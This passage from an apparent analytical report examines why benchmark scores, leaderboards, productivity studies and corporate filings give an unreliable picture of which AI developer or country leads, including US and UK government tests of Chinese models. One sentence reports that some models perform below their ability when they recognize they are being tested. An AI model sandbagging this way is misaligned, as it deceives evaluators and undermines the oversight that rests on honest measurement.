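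The overstatement grows with the number of contenders. It averages 1.1 points with two equal models and 3.1 points with ten. It shrinks when one model is far better than the rest, because that model would usually come first without luck.

A close ranking may mean little. The four scores from April spanned 3 points from top to bottom. If Epoch's errors were independent and about 2 points each, the scores of four equally capable models would typically span about 4 points, so the April scores were consistent with the models being equally capable.

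One correction is to pull each score toward the average of its group. If the true abilities of leading models vary about as much as the measurement errors do, the best estimate lies halfway between a model's score and the group's average. A model that scores 158 in a group averaging 155 would then get an estimate of 156.5. But it is hard to know how much the true abilities vary. Another remedy is to retest the winner on new questions, since a lucky error is unlikely to recur.

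New records need the same caution. Fable 5.2's 174 was higher than expected from the trend for earlier reasoning models. This could be a sign that AI is speeding up AI research, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that it is only one data point.

### Errors that the intervals leave out

An interval covers only the kinds of error that its method models. Artificial Analysis estimates from repeated runs that its index has a 95% interval of less than ±1%. That interval covers how much a score would change if the company ran the same tests again, but not how much it depends on the choice of tests, which can matter far more. On version 4.1.1 of the index, according to figures released with Astra, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and ranked fourth, behind three Claude models. After Artificial Analysis revised its set of tests, Astra tied for first with Fable 5.1 at 53, and its lead over its predecessor,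 GPT-5.6 Sol, grew from 0.3 points to 6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Contamination is another source of error. If test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce solutions it couldn't have worked out. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. When OpenAI tested it on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, it scored 39.0%. Contamination probably doesn't account for the whole 61-point drop, since the new problems may also have been harder. But the perfect score was clearly a poor guide to how the model would handle flaws it hadn't seen before.

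Contamination affects a ranking when some models benefit more than others. A newer model has usually trained on more recent text, so its training data is more likely to include a published test than an older model's. Developers can also train models to do well on particular kinds of questions without leaking any answers. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the scores understate how far those models are behind closed ones.

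The tools around a model, called a harness or scaffold, can change its score more than a new generation of the model would. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard interface and 99.9% with a different harness, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. Both figures are informative, but comparing one company's standard result with another's best result would be almost no evidence of which model is better.

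Spending differs widely too. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Fable 5.2 used 275 million output tokens on the tests in the index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. At $26.54 per task, it was the most expensive of the 73 models with a listed cost. Because Fable 5.2 came first at an expensive setting, a rival might close part of the gap by spending as much, and a ranking at equal cost could have a different leader. When Astra tied with Fable 5.1 in September, it cost about 40% as much per task.

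Evaluators try to reduce such differences by preparing each model separately. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate set, look for cheating and check whether it had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A developer can spend months learning how to get the best performance from its own model, so an outsider who puts equal effort into each model may not bring them all to the same fraction of their ability. METR also doesn't test every leading model. As of its May 8, 2026 update, it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

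Some models also perform below their ability when they recognize that they are being tested.

Time horizons are also uncertain because METR has to estimate how long each task takes a person, and its published intervals treat those estimates as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that allowing for uncertainty in the estimates widens the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

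That last error does little damage to a ranking, because METR uses the same human times for every model. If the error stretches all the times by the same proportion, the order of the models and the ratios between them stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The error matters more for a claim about one model, such as that it cannot do a week's work. It could also distort a comparison if people's times were wrong mainly on the hardest tasks, which separate the leading models.

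### When the tests run out

A test can rank models only if some of them fail where others succeed. Epoch AI therefore calculates a model's index for a domain such as math only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two tests in that domain.

Perfect scores are a problem for a fitted index. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, a model reaches 100% only if its capability is infinite, so the calculation has to replace 100% with a slightly lower number. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that this choice affects the results. On a test with a slope of 3, a score of 99% puts a model 1.5 units above the test's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 2.3 units above. If this were the only test, the difference of 0.8 units would exceed a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured in 2025. Results from other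 tests reduce the effect, but fewer tests can do so as models reach the maximum score on more of them.

METR reached the limit of its own tests in spring 2026. Its suite had 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or longer, up from 14. In March it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of the interval are about 11 months of progress apart.

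Other evidence suggested that the model's true horizon was longer. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used the relationship between Anthropic's index scores and METR's earlier results to predict a horizon of 40.3 hours. METR's longest task takes a person about 30 hours, so its suite could not have confirmed that figure.

The formula for time horizons shows why passing every available task gives so little information. Suppose the five hardest tasks in a suite each take 16 hours, and β, the steepness of the curve, is 1. A model with a horizon of 100 hours would pass each task 86% of the time and all five 48% of the time. A model with a horizon of 1,000 hours would pass all five 92% of the time. The second model has ten times the horizon but is only about twice as likely to pass all five. If both models pass everything, the test can't rank them or put an upper limit on either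 one's abilities, since any stronger model would also pass everything.

METR had the same difficulty in its next attempts to set an upper limit. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some that no public model it had tested had solved. Mythos 5 solved some of those, and METR concluded that it could not find an upper limit with these tasks. But Mythos 5 sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged from these weaknesses and other evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate multiweek research projects.

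When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on one task (an AI training competition with a limited budget) and more information from Anthropic. That judgment compares two models from the same company. To rank Mythos 5.2 against GPT-6.2 Astra in this way, METR would need similar information from OpenAI and a way to put the two companies' answers on one scale.

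Evaluators can write harder tasks, but this takes time. If two skilled people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks to establish how long they take, that is 3,200 hours of work before any model is tested. METR has nevertheless added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A task that every model fails sets a provisional limit on what they can all do, but evaluators can't use it, or a task that every model passes, to rank them.

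A different approach is to measure how much a model helps people with a task that has no maximum score. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and each comparison takes many hours of skilled work. But better models can keep producing faster scripts even after they reach the maximum score on ordinary tests.

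### Lower bounds and claims about rivals

A test result is usually a lower bound on capability. A model that completes a task without cheating or remembering the answer can do that task, but a model that fails may still have the ability and need a better prompt, another tool or more computing time. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large this effect can be. Someone who had seen only the 62.7% score would have concluded that the model could not solve puzzles it later solved with another harness.

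To show that it leads, a developer needs a lower bound on its own model's capability and an upper bound on every rival's. It can get the lower bound by carefully tuning its model and recording how it performs. The upper bound is much harder, because each rival knows best how to use its own model and does not have to publish its strongest result. If rivals also pass every available test, even a thorough outside evaluation cannot establish the upper bound.

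Suppose a developer spends months on its own model and gets a score of 160, then runs a rival's public model with ordinary settings and gets 155. The gap looks like a little over four months of progress. If the rival's own engineers could get another 4 points out of the same model, the lead falls to less than a month. If the rival also has an unreleased model that is 3 points better, the developer is 2 points behind. Repeating the original tests would narrow the interval around both scores, but it would not show that the rival's public model could score higher or that the rival has a better one.

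## Why a developer's view of its own position is unreliable

A developer knows much more about its own models than about anyone else's. It also chooses which results to publish, and that choice can affect its sales, share price and treatment by regulators. Its judgment of who leads can therefore be wrong even when every score it reports is accurate.

### Choosing the tests, settings and rivals

When a company announces a model, it decides which tests to include, how to run each model and which competitors to show. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, but the gap between their scores varies randomly from test to test, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Both companies run the same 20 tests. If A publishes only the eight tests that most favor its model, the model will appear to lead by about 3.7 points on average. B can show an equally large lead by publishing its own best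 eight, even if both companies report their scores accurately.

Companies often have a defensible reason for leaving out a test. Models may already score near the maximum, customers may not care about it, or a rival may not have published a score. But a company will probably look harder for such a reason when its own model did badly. Readers can look for tests that a company reported for its previous model and then dropped, and check whether anyone independent has run them on the new one.

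Developers also choose which settings and rival models to use in a comparison. One of the Gemini scores in Anthropic's table, for example, comes from the medium setting. Suppose the choice of tests adds 2 points on Epoch's index to a developer's apparent lead, the settings add 2, and comparing with a rival's previous model instead of its newest adds 2 more. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, those 6 points equal about five months of progress, which is probably more than any US frontier company's lead.

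Independent testing can only partly check a developer's claims about its own position. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was the world's most intelligent model. Epoch's index supported the claim, but the model ranked fourth on the older version of the Artificial Analysis index.

A company's internal comparisons can have a bias similar to that of a selective launch table, even though its leaders can see all the results. Engineers use internal tests to decide which version of a model to keep, and the version with the highest score usually owes some of that score to luck. Over time, the company's models also become good at whatever its tests measure. Rivals' models have not gone through this selection, so the company's tests tend to favor its own models even if nobody intended that. Most of the tests in Anthropic's index are its own, so this bias may account for some of Fable 5.2's three-point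 lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on that index.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Public leaderboards can reward selection too. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings with the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

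*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the organizers let a few companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had as many as 27 private variants on the site in one month before it released Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also benefited from extensive private testing.

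In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that picking the best of ten variants raised the published rating by about 100 points. If variants' ratings are normally distributed, the best of ten averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 27 averages 2.0, so most of the benefit comes from the first few variants.

Some of that benefit may be real. If the variants differ in quality and the company releases the best one, its customers get a better model. But the winning variant probably also had lucky votes. And the site did not guarantee that customers could use the model on its leaderboard, so a company could in principle earn a rating with a variant that pleased voters and then sell a different one.

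The large companies also received more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google got 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. On some days the site showed models from Google or OpenAI in up to 34% of contests, about ten times the highest rate for a provider such as Allen AI. Developers can train on the data they receive. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret such gains more as fitting a model to the leaderboard than as improving it in general.

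Removing models also made the ratings less reliable, because Bradley–Terry ratings compare models partly through shared opponents. The organizers had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. In November 2024, Cohere had asked the organizers why they seemed to be showing its model less often than others. The following month the organizers published a policy that promised to show all models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues still saw differences afterward, so they did the full study. They recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to a few private variants at a time, such as three.

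A company trying to work out its own position knows how many variants it tried but not how many its rivals tried. It can retest its own winner on new votes to remove the luck, but it can't do this for a rival's published score. If variants' ratings have a standard deviation of 65 points, which would produce the 100-point gain in the simulation, selection could have added nothing to a rival's rating (one variant), 100 points (ten variants) or about 130 points (27 variants).

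### Misjudging one's own speed

To forecast whether its lead will last, a company has to know how fast it is improving, which increasingly depends on how much AI helps its staff. People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR that gave 16 programmers 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task.

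The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so even at the low end the programmers were wrong about the direction of the effect.

The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The more lasting result is that the programmers didn't notice it. A research director who asks staff how much AI speeds them up gets the same kind of estimate.

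METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for new recruits was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. AI helps most on tasks like these, so leaving them out makes it look less useful. Time records were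 also poor for people who ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running.

Frontier developers would have the same problem if they ran such a trial themselves. The more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will agree to work without it, and the harder it is to find out how fast the work would have gone otherwise. Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but rely again on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked mainly how much more value they created with AI, since AI can change which tasks people choose. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise not have been worth the time, and counting all the hours saved would exaggerate the benefit.

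Output figures are easier for a company to collect, but they can mislead too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That does not make its research eight times as fast, because research also includes other work, such as running experiments and deciding what to try. If writing code takes up 30% of a project and AI makes only that part eight times as fast, the project takes 0.7 + 0.3/8, or about 74%, of its original time, which is a speed-up of less than 1.4 times. Some of the extra code may also be worth less than what engineers would have written by hand.

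Anthropic's safety policy allows for this difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy defines a doubling of progress as achieving in one year what would have taken two. Anthropic notes in the policy that this "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity.

Uncertainty about how fast AI systems are improving can easily be larger than a typical lead. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Most of them thought its models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Suppose a company is two months ahead and expects to double its pace for six months while its rival's pace stays the same. It will forecast a lead worth eight months of progress at the old rate. If its pace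 instead rises to 1.3 times the old rate and the rival's rises to 1.6 times, the lead will shrink to less than a week.

### Noticing an acceleration afterward

A company can also fail to notice that it has sped up. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's share-sale filings. Its *S-1*, the registration statement a US company submits before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26, 2026. Anthropic revised the section on risks twice over the next 15 days.

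Zinner compared the three versions of Anthropic's S-1. In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterward. A week later, in the first amendment on November 2, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until after the fact. The second amendment, *S-1/A-2*, filed on November 10, keeps this admission.

Companies have a legal reason to make such corrections, because investors can sue over a filing that describes a problem as possible when it has already happened. The admission is still informative, because Anthropic had more data on its own progress than anyone else, had a safety policy that depended on measuring that progress, and had nothing obvious to gain from saying it had noticed late.

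A developer's view of its own position is unreliable partly because much of the evidence, in the words of the filing, "is derived from lagging indicators". Researchers find better methods, train a model with them and test it, but they can see that the trend has changed only after several such models. By then the research that produced the change is months old.

A rough calculation shows how long the last step can take. If capability has been rising by 14 index points a year and the pace suddenly doubles, new models will be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. With a standard error of about 2 points on each score, a gap of that size could still be due to chance. The gap reaches 4 points, or two standard errors, after about three and a half months. This assumes that the company knows the old trend exactly and tests a new model at just the right moment, so it would probably take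 longer in practice. Training time adds to the delay. If frontier companies are usually only a few months apart, one of them could gain or lose first place before it could detect a change of pace in its own measurements.

A company that notices faster progress still has to work out what caused it. Anthropic's technical reports suggested that one exceptional model, Mythos Preview, produced a single jump. METR later attributed most of the faster trend to AI's help with research, though with much less confidence than it had in the trend itself. These explanations lead to very different forecasts. After three months, a single jump worth three months of progress and a lasting doubling of pace would both put the company three months ahead of its old trend. After a year, it would still be three months ahead if there had been a single jump, but twelve months ahead if its pace had doubled.

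Anthropic's official view of itself also changed quickly. On November 2 it said that it "may imminently meet" a threshold for AI-driven acceleration (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

### Reasons to claim more and reasons to claim less

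Customers want the best model and investors want a company that will win, so developers have a commercial reason to overstate their position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A company with that plan has to persuade investors that its research is accelerating.

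The suspicion that Anthropic's warnings of danger double as advertising extends beyond its Mythos models. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if other developers agreed and someone could enforce the slowdown. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". The accusation is hard to test because an honest company with dangerous models would issue the same warnings.

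With regulators, a developer has a reason to understate its capabilities instead. A company that says it has the most capable system invites stricter rules for that system, and one that reports a dangerous ability may have to delay a release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Mowshowitz thinks the filing as a whole plays down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so that Anthropic sounds as much like a normal company as possible.

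According to Zinner, METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company had sped up. The understatement doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted to avoid regulation, because the company also removes information that could help competitors. Either motive would lead the public to underestimate Anthropic's capability.

Companies also have mixed motives when they describe their rivals. A company will stress how far behind its rivals are when it wants to sell its model, and how close they are when it wants to justify moving quickly or oppose a pause. It may do both in the same month for different audiences. Employees who own shares, or who have spent years arguing that the company must stay ahead for the sake of safety, may come to believe whichever version suits them.

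Outsiders can allow for these incentives by asking how likely a company would be to make the same statement if it were false. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a company leads. If it would claim the lead 90% of the time when ahead and 60% of the time when behind, the claim should raise their estimate only to 60%. If the company instead admits it is behind, and would do so 30% of the time when behind but only 2% of the time when ahead, the admission should raise their estimate of the chance that it is behind from 50% to about 94%. Anthropic's statement that it had missed an acceleration is evidence of this stronger kind, because it made the company look worse. But admitting weakness to a regulator may serve a company's interests as much as boasting to a customer, so outsiders also have to consider the audience.

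### What a developer can learn about rivals' unreleased models

Even an unbiased company can't fully compare itself with its rivals, because it can test its own unreleased models but only the models its rivals have released. For example, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it had already had a stronger internal model since September. A rival that tested Fable on release day would have been measuring Anthropic's position from roughly two months earlier.

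Companies therefore look for indirect evidence, and evidence about computing capacity is the easiest to find. Rijo reports that Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its commitment to Google's cloud service alone was about $121.3 billion, up from the $114.5 billion disclosed a week earlier. A rival can infer from these figures that Anthropic will be able to train very large models for years. It can infer much less about the models Anthropic has now, because the commitments extend over about two decades and cover computers that serve customers as well as those that train models.

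Short-term spending reflects more recent activity but is just as hard to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost it far more than long-term ones. A rival would have trouble telling whether this spending was for a large training run or for serving customers, since Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion in the same quarter. Efficiency matters too, because a company that needs half as much computation as another to reach the same capability can match it with half the hardware. Computing capacity is therefore enough to conclude that a small developer is unlikely to be at the frontier, but not to determine which of two large ones is a month ahead.

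Published results from an internal model are much better evidence, because they set a minimum for the rival's ability. If a rival announces that an unreleased model has solved a problem that no released model can solve, the rival had at least that ability when it did the work, which may have been weeks before the announcement. The rival may be more capable than the result shows, but it may also have published one success out of many attempts or relied on help from people. Scores can be useless for comparison if only the rival can reproduce the test, as with the pretraining loss of OpenAI's November model.

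The timing of releases is a weak signal of a company's progress. A company that has released nothing for four months may have run into difficulties, or it may be testing a much stronger model. Some recent delays had nothing to do with a lack of progress. Lotz reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 to work on safety and security, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted this. OpenAI delayed training in September because of an incident. Without these explanations, a rival would have seen only silence in both cases.

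Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving future models. Such practices make it harder to infer from a release date when the developer first had the ability. A series of releases is somewhat more useful than a single date. If a rival has released a better model every two months for a year, it probably has the next one in training, though its competitors can't tell how good that model will be.

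Sales can reveal something about released models that tests miss. Mowshowitz attributes slower growth in Anthropic's third-quarter revenue partly to a temporary decline in the practical quality of its models relative to rivals'. But seasonal demand may also have contributed, and sales give no direct information about unreleased models, which customers can't buy.

Staff who change employers bring more specific knowledge. Someone who worked on a rival's training methods knows which approaches succeeded and roughly what the rival planned to do next. However, trade-secret law restricts what a new employer may use, and the knowledge starts to go out of date once the person leaves. If the rival's model improves substantially every two or three months, someone who left four months ago may never have seen the current version. The number of people who move is less informative than what they know,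 because engineers also move for money, for more computing time, or because they disagree with their employer.

A leak can provide the most precise evidence, such as a test score or the end date of a training run. It can also be false, out of date or deliberate. A company that wants to impress investors may let a high score get out. Ten news stories may all come from one person. A leak is most useful when it includes something others can check, such as a solution to an open problem. If it contains only a claim that a rival's new model is far ahead, a developer should give it little more weight than a launch announcement.

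### How a company can be behind without knowing it

Whether a developer is ahead can depend heavily on its rival's internal model. For example, a developer's best released model might be 2 months ahead of its rival's, and its internal model 2 months ahead of that. Its internal model would then be 4 months ahead of anything the rival has released. The developer doesn't know how far the rival's internal model is ahead of the rival's released one, but thinks any gap from 0 to 6 months is equally likely.

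The developer is behind if that gap is more than 4 months. This covers 2 of the 6 possible months, so the probability is one third. The developer could be anywhere from 4 months ahead to 2 months behind, and on average it is 1 month ahead.

Suppose that, with the same figures, the developer needs 3 months to repair a flaw. Its lead is at least that long only if the rival's gap is 1 month or less, which has a probability of one sixth. If the developer compared its internal model with the rival's released one, it would believe it had a 4-month lead and enough time for the repair. If it compared only released models, it would think it was 2 months ahead and would lose first place if it made the repair.

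The one-third figure depends on the range assumed for the rival's gap. If the developer had good reason to think that the gap was between 1 and 3 months, it would be certain to be ahead, by 1 to 3 months. The developer's own practice gives some guidance, since companies that do similar testing before release may take a similar time over it. But that assumption fails when a rival holds back a model for safety reasons or for use in its own research. In those cases the rival's hidden model may be unusually strong.

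Better tests of released models would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the model that the developer cannot test. The 2-month lead in the example is itself an estimate, with a standard error of about 2.4 months if its errors are typical of Epoch's index. Including that uncertainty raises the chance of being behind only from 33% to 37%.

Indirect evidence can change the answer more. Suppose the rival publishes a result that required a model at least 3 months ahead of its released one. The gap is then between 3 and 6 months, and the chance that the developer is behind doubles to two thirds.

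A rival's silence is also evidence, but its strength depends on how often the rival publishes striking results. Suppose the rival would publish such a result half the time if its gap were more than 4 months, and never if it were less. If it publishes nothing, the chance that the developer is behind falls from 33% to 20%. If the rival would publish only a tenth of the time, silence reduces the chance only to 31%, so a developer would be seriously mistaken to treat a secretive rival's silence as proof of its own lead.

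More rivals make first place less likely. If the developer has three rivals like the one in the example, and the gaps are independent, it has a two-thirds chance of being ahead of each one but only a 30% chance of being ahead of all three. The gaps would probably not be fully independent, since a new safety concern might lead every company to hold models back at once. That would raise the chance of leading all three somewhat above 30%, but not above two thirds.

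Two companies can also reach conflicting conclusions from sound reasoning. Suppose A and B have equally good released models, and each has an internal model 4 months beyond its released one, so they are level. If each thinks the other's internal model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6 months beyond its released one, each will conclude that it has a two-thirds chance of being ahead. If both internal models were only 1 month beyond, the companies would still be level, but each would conclude that it had a five-sixths chance of being behind.

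## How governments judge which country is ahead

Like companies, governments can't directly see a foreign rival's unreleased models, but they have more ways to learn about them. They can test the models the rival sells or gives away, count its chips and data centers, and spy on it. Most published work of this kind is about China, whose leading developers often release open-weight models that a foreign government can download and test.

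### American tests of Chinese models

In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does most of the public testing. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, level with GPT-5.

CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and math. It estimated one ability score for each model from the model's results on individual tasks, weighting the five fields equally. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% interval of ±28, so random error can't explain the gap. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

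Most of the difference comes from three tests. V4 scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract puzzles, 44% to 78% on rewriting programs in another language, and an estimated 32% to 71% on hacking challenges. On the other six tests, V4 was within seven points of GPT-5.5. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of only about two months, so the choice of tests changed the estimated lag by six months.

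CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it can't have picked the ones that V4 happened to fail. The puzzles and the programming test are also not public, so V4 is unlikely to have trained on them. But V4 also did badly on the hacking challenges, which come from a public platform, so it is probably weaker at long, practical tasks as well as less familiar with the private questions.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cybersecurity, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Z.ai had ranked the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on CAISI's private programming test it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

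CAISI tried to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It ran the model on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the model was running correctly. It also used Z.ai's custom prompt for math; scores were 5–10% lower without it. It used versions of the US models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. One of these was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. The US government can therefore test some restricted American models, but for China it usually has only what the developers have published.

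There is less evidence on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a test that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI ran together before Moonshot released the weights. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

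According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best US models, such as Claude Fable. The joint test contradicts this claim for cyberattacks, but it covered no other field, and K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark. Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes compared K3's score of 32.2% with an average of 76.2% for US models they did not name. Without those models' names and release dates, outsiders can't work out how many months behind K3 is.

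The two institutes limited how many tokens each model could use, which makes the test fair but may understate the threat from a cheap model. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed model in seven of ten. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times with Kimi K3 has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, close to the 70% chance from one try with the best closed model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and defenders of a real network might notice the failed attempts.

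CAISI is also part of a government with a stake in the answer. When it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That doesn't make the scores wrong, but officials who want to hear that their country is winning may give more attention and money to tests that show this. Publishing the methods and scores helps, as does testing by other countries.

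### What the UK measures

AISI used its own tests and got a similar result to CAISI's on cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models of spring and summer 2026 four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from novice level to the level of an expert with more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from the 32-step network attack, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to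 improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

AISI measures lag as the age of the closed model that an open-weight model now matches. A government deciding whether it can delay without being overtaken needs to know its lead, which is how long the rival will take to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if the rival advances as fast as the leader did. Suppose a rival is 10 index points behind, and the leader gained those points in four months. The lag is four months, but a rival that gains 1 point a month will need ten months to reach today's frontier.

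This matters for AISI's result because the leading models' rate of improvement changed. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever observed. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

A later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, closed some of that gap. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write for Anthropic that it can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview about five months earlier because it had the same ability. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about free competitors, but Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超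 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### Why estimates of the gap differ

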